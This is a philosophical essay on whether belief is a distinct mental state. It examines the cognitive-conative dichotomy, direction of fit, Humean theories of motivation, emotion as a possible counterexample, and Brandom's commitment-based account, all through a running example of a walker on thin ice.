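# Is belief a distinct kind of mental state? Belief, desire, emotion and the cognitive-conative dichotomy

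## What the dispute is about

Philosophers of mind usually sort mental states into two families. Beliefs, expectations and suspicions represent how things are, while desires and wishes move people to change them. Everyday explanation relies on the same sorting. We might say, for example, that Sydney walked to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it and wanted one. Two groups of critics reject this picture. One doubts that the word "belief" names any particular inner state. The other holds that emotions fit into neither family, and some of its members say the same of desires.

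A walker at the edge of a frozen lake wants to reach the far shore. She believes that the ice is thin, because she can see dark patches in it and has just heard a crack. She is afraid that it will not hold her, and she steps back.

Her wanting, believing and fearing are all intentional states, which means only that they are about something, such as the shore, the ice or what the ice will do. On some views, the numbness in her toes is a bare sensation that is not about anything. Philosophers analyse most intentional states as propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards a content that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition.

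Attitude and content can vary separately. A woman walking on ice fears that it will break, her companion believes that it will, and a boy on the bank hopes that it will. The content is the same for all three, but their attitudes to it differ. The woman also believes many things at once, such as that the ice is thin and that it is winter, mostly without thinking about them. The question of whether belief is a distinct kind of mental state is therefore about the attitude, and asks what makes her relation to "the ice is thin" a case of *believing* it.

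The most common answer appeals to functional role, meaning what typically causes a state and what the state typically causes. The article on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the role of belief into inputs, outputs and interactions with other mental states. The walker's belief comes from evidence (the dark patches and the crack) and guides what she does. She also reasons from it, and when she notices a heavy sledge beside her, she concludes that the ice will not hold the sledge either.

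The walker's belief alone does not determine what she does. A diver who wants to test a dry suit in freezing water could share that belief exactly and step forward. Roderick Chisholm made this point in 1957 against philosophers who hoped to define belief by behaviour alone, and functionalists build it into their account. On their account, if someone desires an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, she will perform the action, other things being equal. At the lake they are not equal, because the walker wants to reach the far shore but wants more strongly not to drown, and she believes that walking out would probably drown her. This explanation of why she steps back does not mention fear.

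### The shopper and the detective

The two families are cognitive states, whose function is to represent how things are, and conative states, whose function is to move the agent towards some outcome. Belief is the standard example of a cognitive state, and desire of a conative one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* illustrates the cognitive family with believing, suspecting and expecting, and the conative family with desiring, wishing and hoping. It includes fearing in its general list of attitudes, but not as an example of either family.

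The usual way to explain the difference comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in his basket. Suppose "butter" is on both lists, but the basket contains margarine. The detective should correct his list by replacing "butter" with "margarine". Making the same change to the shopper's list would not correct his mistake, because he picked up the wrong item, so he should put back the margarine and get butter.

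Anscombe wanted to separate practical thought, including the knowledge people have of their own intentional actions, from the "speculative" thought of an observer, as Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998). This was a narrower aim than classifying mental states. Later philosophers called the contrast "direction of fit" and used it to distinguish beliefs from desires. It is hard to define exactly, but the walker at the lake illustrates the informal idea. If a drill shows that the ice is thirty centimetres thick, she should give up her belief that it is thin. If she is still on the near shore at nightfall, her desire to reach the far shore is unsatisfied, but nothing is wrong with the desire.

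The cognitive-conative dichotomy is the claim that every intentional state is cognitive, conative, or a compound of separable cognitive and conative parts. Because the claim allows compounds, its defenders can accommodate many states that seem to fit neither kind alone. Hoping that the ice will hold, for example, seems to involve both wanting it to hold and thinking that it might. A defender can say that hope has a conative part and a cognitive part.

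### Why fear is awkward

Fear looks cognitive in that it can be mistaken. If the ice is thirty centimetres thick, the walker is in no danger and her fear misrepresents the lake, much as the detective's list misrepresented the basket. Philosophers call danger the "formal object" of fear, meaning the property that someone ascribes to a thing in fearing it.

But fear also looks conative, because it makes her step back. The philosopher Bennett Helm, in *Emotions and Motivation*, distinguishes such actions from trembling, which fear merely causes. Someone who ducks out of fear acts intentionally, and the fear explains what the ducking is for. Helm adds that if a person never or rarely acted out of fear, one would have to ask whether she was capable of fear at all.

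Philosophers have tried several ways of fitting emotion into the cognitive-conative dichotomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on emotion, Hobbes treated the passions as kinds of appetite and aversion, and Kant too placed emotions on the conative side. By the 1970s the leading approach was to analyse emotions into components. In Helm's summary, a frightened person believes that she faces a danger, wants to get away from it, and has a sinking sensation in her stomach. Scarantino describes a version that Marks published in 1984, in which an emotion results from a belief combined with a strong desire. The approach is still in use, and *Emotions as Metarepresentational States of Mind* outlines a computational form of it, in which hardwired mechanisms monitor a person's beliefs and desires and signal important changes, such as the frustration of a desire.

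If any of these analyses is right, fear is not a counterexample to the dichotomy. The walker's belief represents the state of the ice and her desire moves her to act, so her fear only seemed to be a single state that did both.

Helm objects that, on this analysis, everything useful about fear comes from the belief and the desire, so whatever is distinctively emotional about it becomes pointless or worse. He quotes Jerome Shaffer, who accepted that conclusion in 1983 and could see no general justification for having emotions. The result is uncomfortable, but it doesn't refute the analysis, since a defender can accept it as Shaffer did.

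A calm rescue worker presents a more direct difficulty. He stands beside the walker, believes as firmly as she does that the ice is dangerous, and wants just as much to stay off it, but he is not afraid. So fear must be more than that belief and desire, or a special form of one of them. Those who divide emotions into components can identify the extra element as bodily sensation or the strength of the desire. Helm says it lies in how the walker evaluates her situation. On his view, she *feels* the ice as a danger worth avoiding, and this feeling does not split into a representing part and a motivating part. *Emotional Intentionality* (2018) describes a broader family of such views, on which emotions are about the world in their own way, not one derived from beliefs and desires, and reports that these views seem to be gaining support.

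Fear is a convenient example for the critics, but a conclusion about fear may not apply to emotions in general, because emotions differ widely in how strongly they motivate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts rage, which brings strong motivations to act, with sadness, which does not. A single exception would still refute the dichotomy, which is a claim about every intentional state. But the critics would need much more than one exception to show that emotions as a group form a third family.

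### Two claims that are easy to run together

"Belief is not a distinct kind of mental state" can mean at least two things, and neither follows from the other.

According to the *answerability claim*, "belief" is a generic term for being answerable for something, rather than the name of any one inner state. When the walker tells her companion that the ice is thin, she becomes answerable for it. He can ask how she knows, and he can object if she then sends his dog across. On this view, to say that she believes the ice is thin is to keep track of what she is answerable for in this way. One walker might have a sentence about the ice running through her head, another a mental picture of a crack, and a third only a settled habit of keeping to the bank. If all three are answerable in the same way, all three believe that the ice is thin. The main source of the view is Robert Brandom, who calls this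 kind of tracking "scorekeeping".

The chief opponents of the answerability claim are representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, who hold that the walker believes the ice is thin only if a representation with that content plays the right role in her head. One can reject their view without accepting Brandom's. Some philosophers identify belief with a pattern of dispositions and compare it to a personality trait, since a person can be extraverted without having any single mental state that makes her so. They agree with Brandom that no one inner state need be the belief. But someone could have the pattern of dispositions without ever having spoken to anyone, so having it is not the same as being answerable to other people.

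The *no-division claim* is that some intentional states are neither cognitive, nor conative, nor a compound of separable parts. It can be stated without the word "belief".

One can accept the answerability claim and keep the division between the cognitive and the conative. A philosopher might describe the walker's mind with two lists. The first contains whatever the walker must take back if the facts turn out otherwise, such as that the ice is thin. The second contains whatever the walker must bring about to get what she is after, such as reaching the far shore. Fear goes on both lists. The philosopher thinks two such lists can record everything worth recording about anyone's mind, but she does not assume that any entry corresponds to something in the walker's head. For her, "belief" names no inner state, and the dichotomy still holds between two sorts of answerability.

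A philosopher who agrees with Fodor about belief could accept the no-division claim and still hold that belief is a fully distinct kind of mental state. He would think that the walker's belief that the ice is thin is a sentence of an inner language, stored in her head. He would think that her fear is a different inner state, which both registers the danger and drives her back, and that no analysis can separate the registering from the driving.

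Helm's own position shows that the second combination is not far-fetched. In *Emotions and the cognitive–conative divide* (2001), a chapter of his book *Emotional Reason*, he argues that an adequate account of our evaluative attitudes requires giving up the assumption of a divide. In the book's introduction, which Wordtrade's *Rational Emotion* reproduces, he describes emotion, desire and evaluative judgement as both cognitive and conative. He does not include plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that the ice is three centimetres thick, so his argument is compatible with the standard picture of those beliefs.

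People confuse the two claims partly because both conflict with the view that beliefs and desires are two collections of items inside the head. Another reason is that Brandom and Helm both use the word "commitment", though they mean different things by it. Brandom means the walker's commitment to a claim, which binds her to whatever follows from that claim. Helm means her commitment to the importance of something, which he calls its import, and this binds her to further emotions and desires. If she is afraid for her life on the ice, for example, she ought also to feel relief when she reaches firm ground.

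Distinguishing the claims also matters because different evidence bears on each. If psychologists found a single kind of stored representation behind everything people call belief, that would count against the part of the answerability claim that denies a common inner state, but fear could still be one indivisible state. If someone split fear cleanly into a belief and a desire, the no-division claim would lose its best example, but Brandom's account of belief would be unaffected.

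### Four positions on the walker's fear

Besides the standard view and those of Brandom and Helm, a fourth position challenges the separation between belief and desire. It has two main forms. One, which *A Puzzle for Evaluation Theories of Desire* calls Doxastic Evaluativism, holds that to desire something just is to believe or judge that it is good. The other allows for "besires", single states with the directions of fit of both belief and desire. *Pleasure and Desire* defends a related view, on which desires represent the value of the options and so can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can, though it does not count them as beliefs.

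Helm rejects the description of fear as a besire, though his view may sound like that. He agrees that one state could not have both directions of fit, because he takes them to exclude each other. He argues instead that direction of fit does not apply to import at all, since what matters to a person and her emotions about it depend on each other and neither comes first.

Brandom's account starts from claims and the reasons people give for them, so the table's entry for fear extends his view.

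| Position | Main holders | The walker's fear |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and desire are two distinct kinds of state | Humeans about motivation, such as Michael Smith; for emotions, Marks | A compound: she believes that the ice is dangerous and wants to avoid the danger, perhaps with a sinking feeling added |
| Talk of belief keeps track of commitments | Robert Brandom | Calling her afraid holds her to something: that the ice is dangerous, and that this is a reason to stay off it. No particular inner state need correspond to the description |
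| Emotions show the division to be false | Helm | One felt evaluation: she is pained by the danger, and being pained by it already is feeling the pull to step back |
| Desires are beliefs, or one state can be both | Doxastic evaluativists; for besires, John McDowell on a common reading | Either her wish to stay off the ice is itself a belief that staying off is good, or a single state both represents the danger and moves her away from it |

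## The view that belief and desire are two distinct kinds of state

On the standard view, the walker steps back because she both believes that the ice is thin and wants not to drown. The view descends from David Hume, who called reason "the slave of the passions" in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought that learning how things are by itself never moves anyone to act. Learning that the ice is three centimetres thick changes what the walker does only because she already wants to stay alive.

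Hume also thought that desires differ in nature from beliefs. He wrote that a desire has no "representative quality" that would make it a copy of anything else. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, read this as a contrast with beliefs, which copy the world when they are true.

If desires copy nothing, it is unclear how they could be mistaken, yet people criticise each other's desires all the time. In *Reason and Desire*, Michael Smith (1988), the best-known modern defender of Hume's theory, explains Hume's answer with an example from Bernard Williams. In Smith's version, a man wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a glass that he believes contains one. In fact it contains gin and petrol. His friends would say that he shouldn't want to drink it, but on Hume's account only his belief about the glass is wrong.

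Smith thinks that Hume's answer is incomplete. Suppose a man wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is one, but has no desire to buy it. All his beliefs may be in order, and he still seems irrational. So there are standards for desires that do not reduce to standards for beliefs. (The standard needs careful wording. Smith wants money and believes that he could get it by killing his wife for the insurance, but he is not irrational for having no desire to do so.)

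Modern Humeans can accept such standards because their theory is about what moves people, not what people ought to want. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) illustrate the difference with a drunk standing on someone's foot. He has what philosophers call a normative reason to get off, whether or not he cares about it. His motivating reason for staying is that he wants to hurt the other person and believes that standing there hurts. According to the Humean theory of motivation, every motivating reason consists of a desire for some outcome and a belief about how to bring it about.

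### Smith's argument

Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, describes the Humean view as pretty standard in the philosophy of mind, and notes that Smith himself calls it a dogma. Smith wanted to give it an argument. He did so at length in a paper in the journal *Mind*, *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), and *Reason and Desire* contains a short version. It comes to this:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
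2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.

So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

Premise 1 rests on the kind of explanation that motives provide. To give someone's motive is to say what her action was for. The walker steps back to stay alive, but if she had slipped backwards, there would be no such purpose. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy, object that motivating reasons are not mental states at all. If asked why she stepped back, the walker would mention the ice, not her own mental states. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, concedes that such considerations motivate in a sense, but replies that they do so only because of their relation to background desires and beliefs. He adds that some agents act without deliberating, so no consideration is in the foreground for them, yet their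 actions still need explaining. His reply seems right, since the thinness of the ice would not have made the diver in the dry suit step back.

Smith bases premise 2 on direction of fit. A mismatch with the world is a ground for changing a belief, but with a goal it is a ground for changing the world. He concludes that beliefs are by nature the wrong kind of state to set goals.

Premise 3 is easier to doubt, because "desire" may have become a label for whatever sets a goal. In 1988 Smith claimed only that the premise seems plausible. *Moral Motivation*, a post on the blog Fake Noûs, argues that when a person wants to do something but refrains because she judges it unjust, she does not refrain out of desire in the ordinary sense of the word. A Humean can answer that she must have wanted to act justly, but if the only evidence for this desire is that she refrained, the theory is true by definition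 and tells us little.

### Could any belief exist without any given desire?

The theory is less trivial once Humeans add that beliefs and desires are "distinct existences", Hume's phrase for things that can exist apart. For any belief and any desire, someone could have the belief without the desire. The walker and the diver illustrate this for the belief that the ice is dangerous. The claim also covers evaluative beliefs. A depressed man, for example, may still believe that his work is worth doing after losing all desire to do it.

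Beliefs can still cause desires. Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard argued that reason might require certain desires of anyone with certain beliefs. For example, if someone believes she can help a stranger get what he wants, reason might require her to want to help. Smith leaves open whether reason requires this. If it does, he says, the belief explains why a rational person has the desire, but it is still not her motive. He compares this to ordinary inference. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, comes to believe that the match is off. The first two beliefs explain the third, but nobody would call them motives for it, since a "motivated belief" is a piece of wishful thinking.

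Other Humeans go further. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a version with two parts. In the wording of Sinhababu's paper on the same subject, the first is that desire is necessary for action and no mental states are necessary besides a desire and a means-end belief. The second is that reasoning can end in a changed desire only if it started from a desire. On this theory, learning that a stranger needs help could not produce a wish to help him by reasoning alone. Petersson states the general model equally strongly, holding that intentions, decisions, feelings and moods either reduce to beliefs and desires or are contingent factors that belong to another level of explanation. On this model, motivation has no third essential element, so the walker's fear could not be one.

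Smith's three premises imply that a desire is present whenever someone acts for a reason, but not that the desire could disappear while all the person's beliefs stayed the same. To establish that, Smith also has to show that no single state could both be answerable to the facts and set a goal. Defenders of besires hold that a single state could do both. Philip Pettit replied within the year, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith's paper had neither brought out the central issue between the two sides nor settled it for the Humeans.

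### The belief box

Representationalists can give the distinction a more concrete form. On Jerry Fodor's theory, to have an attitude is to have a physical representation in one's head and to use it in a certain way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition, which in slightly simplified form is:

*O* has attitude *A* towards *P* if and only if *O* stands in relation *R* to a mental representation that means *P*.

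*O* is any organism, and *R* is the functional or computational role that goes with the attitude, with one role for believing and another for desiring. Philosophers often picture these roles as boxes. If the walker's brain has a sentence meaning "I am on the far shore" in its belief box, she takes herself to have arrived. If the same sentence is in the desire box, she tries to get there.

The boxes are a metaphor that, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, marks a difference in function between believing a claim and, for example, supposing or imagining it. The content stays the same while its use changes. Fodor thinks that this use follows general patterns. Someone who wants P, believes that P won't happen unless Q, and believes that she can bring about Q will try to bring about Q, other things being equal. His example is a man who wants rain, believes that it won't rain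 unless he washes his car, and so washes his car. A wish for rain and a belief that it is raining would play different roles in this pattern, which is why they lead to different behaviour.

The picture makes "distinct existences" easy to understand, because a sentence can be in one box and absent from the other, so each attitude can come and go without the other. The picture also explains how beliefs can cause further beliefs in line with logic. According to Fodor, mental sentences have a structure that the brain's processes respond to, much as a calculator responds to the form of the numerals typed into it. Other representationalists, such as Fred Dretske, do without the inner language or remain neutral about it, and some think the representations could be more like maps.

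But the boxes illustrate the division between belief and desire without proving it. Fodor's definition allows for as many relations as there are attitudes, so it doesn't rule out a relation for fearing, in which one representation both informs the walker about the ice and makes her turn back. To exclude such a state, a defender of the division needs either evidence about how minds work or a principle that keeps the two roles separate, which direction of fit was meant to provide.

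### Smith's definition of direction of fit

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to replace the metaphor of fit with a difference in what beliefs and desires tend to do. He called the result rough and simplified:

- A *belief* that *p* tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*.
- A *desire* that *p* tends to endure in the presence of such a perception, and disposes the person to bring it about that *p*.

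On the informal idea, the walker *should* give up her belief that the ice is thin once a drill shows otherwise. Smith claims that she tends to do so. Her desire to be on the far shore tends to persist when she sees that she is still on the near one, and she starts looking for a bridge.

Smith needs the awkward phrase "a perception with the content that" to keep his definition of belief from being circular. Saying that a driver perceives that the road is wet implies that he believes it is wet, so a definition that mentioned perceiving *that* not-*p* would already rely on the notion of belief. A driver can, however, have a perception with the content that the road is wet without believing that it is, because he may take the perception for an illusion.

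Sobel and Copp argue that it does so but gives wrong results. On a hot day, a dry road often looks as if it has puddles on it. An experienced driver who sees this has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. People tend to give up a belief that conflicts with a perception only if they take the perception to be accurate.

They add cases of beliefs that do not meet the definition. Fred is sure that it won't rain, and he remains sure as black clouds approach, though he agrees that it looks like rain. Nicole is sure that God exists. She admits that the existence of evil makes it appear otherwise, but her confidence does not change. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could make him doubt it. It would be absurd to conclude that Fred and Nicole merely wish their claims were true, or that Jim has no belief about the sum.

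Sue's case is the opposite. She supports the 49ers, an American football team, until they start losing, and then she supports someone else. While she supports them she wants them to win, but her desire disappears when she sees that it isn't being satisfied, as a belief is supposed to disappear when its holder sees that it is false. One might say that what Sue really wants is to be on the winning side. Sobel and Copp reply that even so, she can get this only by actually wanting a particular team to win.

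Smith also tests awkward desires by asking whether the person would buy a ticket in a lottery with the desired thing as the prize. The test doesn't help with Sue, because she wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, and they would not have done so if the victory were awarded as a lottery prize.

A defender of Smith could reply that he describes only what beliefs *tend* to do, and that other factors can block a tendency. Some philosophers explain religious and political beliefs that resist evidence this way. They say the beliefs are responsive to evidence, but something else, such as the need to protect one's self-image, masks the responsiveness. That may be right about Nicole, and perhaps about Fred, but it is far less plausible for the driver, who has no emotional stake in whether the road is dry.

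The individual cases matter less than the dilemma they raise for Smith's definition, which needs a state that removes beliefs but not desires. If that state is a belief that not-*p*, the definition is circular. If it is only an appearance, the person can dismiss it, as the driver does. Sobel and Copp consider whether it could be a perception that the person counts as evidence against *p*, but counting something as evidence already involves having a belief about it.

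They also consider allowing any state with the content that not-*p*, in the hope that only beliefs would give way to such a state. But a new desire not to visit Paris tends to remove an earlier intention to visit, which was not a belief. Someone who becomes contented with never having seen Paris also tends to lose the desire to see it. So this version of the test would count some intentions as beliefs and miss some desires.

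### Definitions by intentions and by norms

In 1992, Lloyd Humberstone proposed a different definition, based on people's intentions about their own attitudes. Someone who believes that *p* intends not to believe it if *p* is false. Someone who desires that *p* intends that *p* should come about, given that she desires it. This definition handles the cases of the driver and Nicole well. Nicole can sincerely intend not to believe in God if there is no God, while denying that she has been shown that there is no God.

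Gregory (2012) argues in *Changing direction on direction of fit* that Humberstone faces a problem similar to Smith's. Such a problem could arise because the walker can carry out her intention to give up a false belief only when she takes the belief to be false, which is itself a belief. An intention is also a state that the world must fit, so the definition uses the contrast it is meant to explain. And a dog presumably believes that there is food in its bowl without having any intentions about its beliefs. Humberstone would probably not be troubled by the circularity. He did not count it as a fault in Smith's account, because he did not read Smith as analysing the concept of belief. Sobel and Copp disagree with that reading, since Smith says he is answering the question of what a desire is.

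Gregory concludes that direction of fit is a matter of norms. Normative definitions specify how people *ought* to respond when mind and world do not match, whatever they actually tend to do. In Mark Platts's well-known formulation, which he did not endorse, beliefs should change to fit the world, while the world should change to fit our desires. John Searle's version, as Kissine (2007) describes it, is about responsibility. The believer is at fault for a false belief, while the world is at fault for an unsatisfied desire, at least from the point of view of the person who has the desire.

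Stubborn believers are no problem for such definitions, because Fred ought to change his mind if he is wrong about the rain, even if he never does. Sobel and Copp raise two other objections.

One problem is that normative definitions are circular in the same way. Suppose the norm is that one ought to believe that *p* only if *p* is the case, whereas it is fine to desire that *p* when it is not. We then need to know why being false is a defect in a belief but being unsatisfied is not a defect in a desire, which is the difference we set out to explain. Nick Zangwill tried to avoid this in 1998 by relating beliefs and desires to other mental states. He proposed that a state is a belief that *p* only if a perceptual experience that *p* would make it rational, and a desire that *p* only if it would by itself make it rational to intend to bring *p* about. But his appeal to perceptual experience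 has the same problem as Smith's appeal to perceptions, because the experience makes the belief rational only for someone who does not regard it as an illusion.

Their other objection is that norms can't define anything, because they depend on what a thing already is. Just as murders are wrong because of non-moral facts about the killings, beliefs ought to track the world because of what beliefs already are. This objection is weaker, because some things do consist in being subject to norms. A piece of wood is a bishop in chess because of how the players may move it, and a bottle cap would serve as well. Much of the disagreement between representationalists and Brandom is about whether belief is like murder or like a bishop in this respect.

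A normative definition creates a different difficulty for Smith, whose theory is meant to explain why people act. *Reason and Desire* describes direction of fit in normative terms, as a matter of grounds for changing the belief or the world, while *The Moral Problem* describes it in terms of dispositions. His argument seems to need both. The driver and Nicole are not counterexamples to the normative version, but having a ground for changing the world does not by itself get anyone to change it. The dispositional version connects desire with action but misclassifies some beliefs and desires.

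Defenders of the standard view can still give a good reply by defining belief and desire together instead of one at a time. They can list what people commonly accept about perception, belief, desire and action, then identify beliefs as the states that fill one place in the whole pattern and desires as the states that fill another. It is then no problem that perceiving something involves believing it, because all the terms are defined at once. Sobel and Copp leave room for this reply, since they allow that a functionalist might distinguish beliefs from desires by broad differences across many roles, including their roles in inference.

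A critic can object that this change weakens Smith's premise 2. If direction of fit only summarises a pattern that most beliefs and desires follow, it cannot show in advance that no state combines parts of both roles. It also does not distinguish belief from other cognitive states, because a scientist should drop a hypothesis that the facts contradict even if she never believed it.

### Harold's doubts about the concept of belief

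Much of the interest in these definitions comes from a puzzle about moral judgements. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, sets out three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent together: moral judgements express beliefs about objective facts, they motivate people, and beliefs cannot motivate by themselves. Cognitivists still hold that moral judgements are beliefs, while non-cognitivists hold that they are closer to desires.

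Harold (2012), in *Cognitivism, Non-Cognitivism, and Skepticism about Folk Psychology*, argues that neither cognitivists nor non-cognitivists can win by analysing what belief is. Someone who sincerely says that torture is wrong is usually motivated to oppose it, which suggests that she is expressing a desire. But her statement also works in arguments as factual statements do, which suggests that she is expressing a belief. For example, "torture is wrong" and "if torture is wrong, then paying for it is wrong" together imply that paying for torture is wrong. Harold thinks that our everyday concept of belief is too incomplete and context-dependent to settle which state she is expressing.

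Harold draws partly on psychology. In research that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the last one, but they explained their choice by some quality they imagined it had. Harold infers that people may know equally little about their criteria for calling something a belief. In a study by Joshua Knobe and Erika Roedder, participants read about a man who feels guilty about acting against a certain value. Most said he really held the value when it was racial equality, and most said he did not when it was racial superiority. Participants' own moral views seemed to affect whether they said he valued something.

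This evidence is indirect. Harold admits that the studies concern valuing, knowledge and intentional action, and that he knew of none on belief itself. He thinks belief is unlikely to be an exception, and cites the dispute about moral judgements as evidence. This is a reasonable guess, but philosophers can disagree about a hard case even when nothing is wrong with the concept.

Philosophers could make the concept more precise, but Harold replies that one of them will define "belief*" to include moral judgements, another will define "belief#" to exclude them, and the everyday concept gives us no way to decide which definition is better. He makes the same complaint about direction of fit. Anyone may stipulate that nothing with a desire's direction of fit counts as a belief, but doing so begs the question in a dispute about whether some beliefs motivate.

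One answer is that Harold's evidence concerns the concept of belief, whereas the standard view concerns the state. In English, "I believe that" can express either deep conviction or doubt, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns against confusing the word or the concept with the mental state. William Lycan holds that "belief" refers to a natural kind, whose nature scientists must discover, as they discovered that water is H₂O. Harold can accept this, because it leaves the question to science, and he objects to attempts to settle it by analysing a concept.

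A defender can also say, as Harold grants, that the everyday concept works well in most cases. The walker's belief that the ice is thin is a clear example. But the cognitive-conative dichotomy is a claim about every intentional state, and moral judgements and fear are too common and too important to set aside as oddities.

Smith's recent work suggests a third answer. He now allows that everyday moral thinking may be more varied than he once imagined, and he no longer rests his theory on it. He starts instead from what it is to be an agent, which he describes as having and exercising the capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy one's desires in it. Harold's evidence about how people use words would not bear on a distinction drawn this way. But Smith would still have to show that the two capacities depend on two kinds of state, since one state might serve both, as Helm thinks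 the walker's fear does.

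## The view that talk of belief keeps track of commitments

Smith and most of his critics look for the mark of belief in the individual believer, whereas Robert Brandom starts from conversation. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he describes the practice of making claims and asking for reasons, and tries to explain thought through that practice, without taking inner representations for granted. Brandom (2018) says that to claim something is to commit oneself, and so to make oneself responsible. A listener understands the claim if he knows what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it.

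Someone can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, and the reverse is also possible. If the walker guesses that the ice is thin and says so, she is committed to that claim but not entitled to it, because she has no good answer to "How do you know?" Her companion, who has studied the dark patches for an hour and cannot make up his mind, may be entitled to the claim without being committed to it.

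Brandom takes the idea of scorekeeping from David Lewis, who in 1979 compared conversations to baseball games. In both, what a move achieves depends on the score so far, and the move changes the score. But a conversation has no official scorer. Each participant keeps score for everyone, himself included. The companion's score for the walker shows in which of her claims he challenges, which he repeats to others, and which he relies on in deciding where to step.

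### Keeping score at the lake

Suppose that the walker asserts something, *p*, and her companion keeps score. He does four things:

1. He adds *p* to the commitments he attributes to her.
2. He adds whatever follows from *p*, given her other commitments.
3. He withdraws any entitlement he had credited her with to claims that are incompatible with *p*.
4. He assesses whether she is entitled to *p*.

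At step 4 he can find her entitled to *p* on several grounds. She may have observed it herself and be a reliable observer of such things. She may have inferred *p* from other claims to which she is entitled, or heard it from someone who was entitled to it. Brandom thinks that people are often treated as entitled until somebody has a reason to challenge them. If the companion finds her entitled, he may repeat the claim on her authority and refer anyone who questions it to her.

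The walker read in the morning paper that the ice was thirty centimetres thick, and for that reason her companion has until now thought her entitled to say it. The walker now drills a hole, measures the ice and makes three assertions.

| The walker asserts | Commitments he adds | Entitlements he changes |
|---|---|---|
| "The ice here is four centimetres thick" | That it is four centimetres thick, and so thinner than ten | Withdraws her entitlement to "thirty centimetres"; grants one to "four centimetres", since she has just measured it |
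| "Ice thinner than ten centimetres isn't safe to walk on" | That rule, and that the ice here isn't safe | Withdraws any entitlement to "The ice here is safe"; grants one to the rule, which she read on the rescue service's notice |
| "The ice here is safe, and I never said it wasn't" | That the ice here is safe | Refuses her an entitlement to "safe" and withdraws the one she had to "not safe" |

She is right that she never said the ice wasn't safe, but pointing this out doesn't free her from her commitment to that claim. Her companion attributed the commitment to her because it follows from her first two assertions, and she still stands by both. To get rid of it, she would have to take one of them back, for example by admitting that she misread the tape. Until she does, she is committed to two incompatible claims and entitled to neither. Her companion stays on the bank. He accepted her measurement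 and her rule while she was entitled to them, so he can go on using them.

"What follows" at step 2 includes more than what follows by formal logic. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, gives the example of inferring that the sky is not blue from the fact that it is red, which is a good inference because of what "red" and "blue" mean. On Brandom's account, the first claim entails the second because nobody can be committed to the sky's being red without being committed to its not being blue. Most philosophers would say instead that the entailment explains the commitment. Brandom holds that the content of a claim consists in its connections of this kind with other claims. He hopes this will explain what a claim means without first supposing that something in the speaker's head represents the sky.

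Since there is no official score, two people can describe the walker differently without either being wrong. Suppose a stranger on the bank knows that she is standing above the inlet of the town waterworks, which she has never heard of. He can truly say that she believes, of the ice above the inlet, that it is safe. But he would be wrong to say that she believes *that* the ice above the inlet is safe, since she would not recognise the claim. In Brandom's terms, the stranger can use his own information to work out her commitments in the first kind of report, but may use only hers in the second.

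### Acknowledged and consequential commitments

Brandom illustrates the difference between steps 1 and 2 with geography. Someone who claims that Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia acknowledges a commitment to that. She is also committed to Philadelphia being east of Pittsburgh, even if she has never thought about it. This second commitment is consequential, meaning that she has it only because it follows from commitments she acknowledges.

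People talk about belief in two ways that match the two kinds of commitment. Suppose a pupil says that Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, but shrugs when his teacher asks which city is further east. The teacher might say that he doesn't believe Philadelphia is further east, because he is not prepared to say so. She might equally say that he does believe it and just hasn't drawn the conclusion. Brandom accepts both ways of talking. In one sense, people believe what they are prepared to avow, and in the other they believe whatever their avowals commit them to.

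In the second sense, anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic already believes every theorem that follows from them, including theorems that nobody will ever prove. No brain could store all of these, so belief in this sense can't consist in having a separate representation for each thing believed. Inconsistent beliefs are also common in this sense, since the pupil may well be committed to a contradiction that he would be unlikely to avow.

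At the end of his discussion of scorekeeping, Brandom concludes that the ordinary word "belief" can mean either the commitments that people acknowledge or the commitments that they have, acknowledged or not. For theoretical purposes, he proposes to replace the word with separate talk of each, rather than try to analyse it. Harold also thinks that the everyday concept is too unsettled to support a theory, but he concludes more pessimistically that philosophers have no good way to choose between sharper versions of it, whereas Brandom keeps two and uses each where it is needed.

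Representationalists answer that only the first sense is about belief. On their view, the pupil believes that Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia and *ought* to believe that Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh, and the teacher who says that he already does is speaking loosely. Ralph Wedgwood describes the connection in this way. Singh, in *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*, explains that when Wedgwood says one belief commits a person to another, he means that it would be irrational for her not to hold the other as well. So the existence of consequential commitments doesn't favour Brandom, since both sides can describe the pupil. They disagree about whether the beliefs he starts with are anything more than commitments he acknowledges.

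### How "belief" becomes a generic word

If believing something is being answerable for it, people can come to believe things in many ways. After measuring the ice, the walker *judges* that it is thin. She *expects* it to crack by noon. She *trusts* her rope to hold her, though she has never considered whether it would. She *fears* that the ice will break. Each of these attitudes is mistaken if the facts are not as it requires, and her companion can challenge any of them, for instance by telling her that the frost will last all day or that the rope is frayed.

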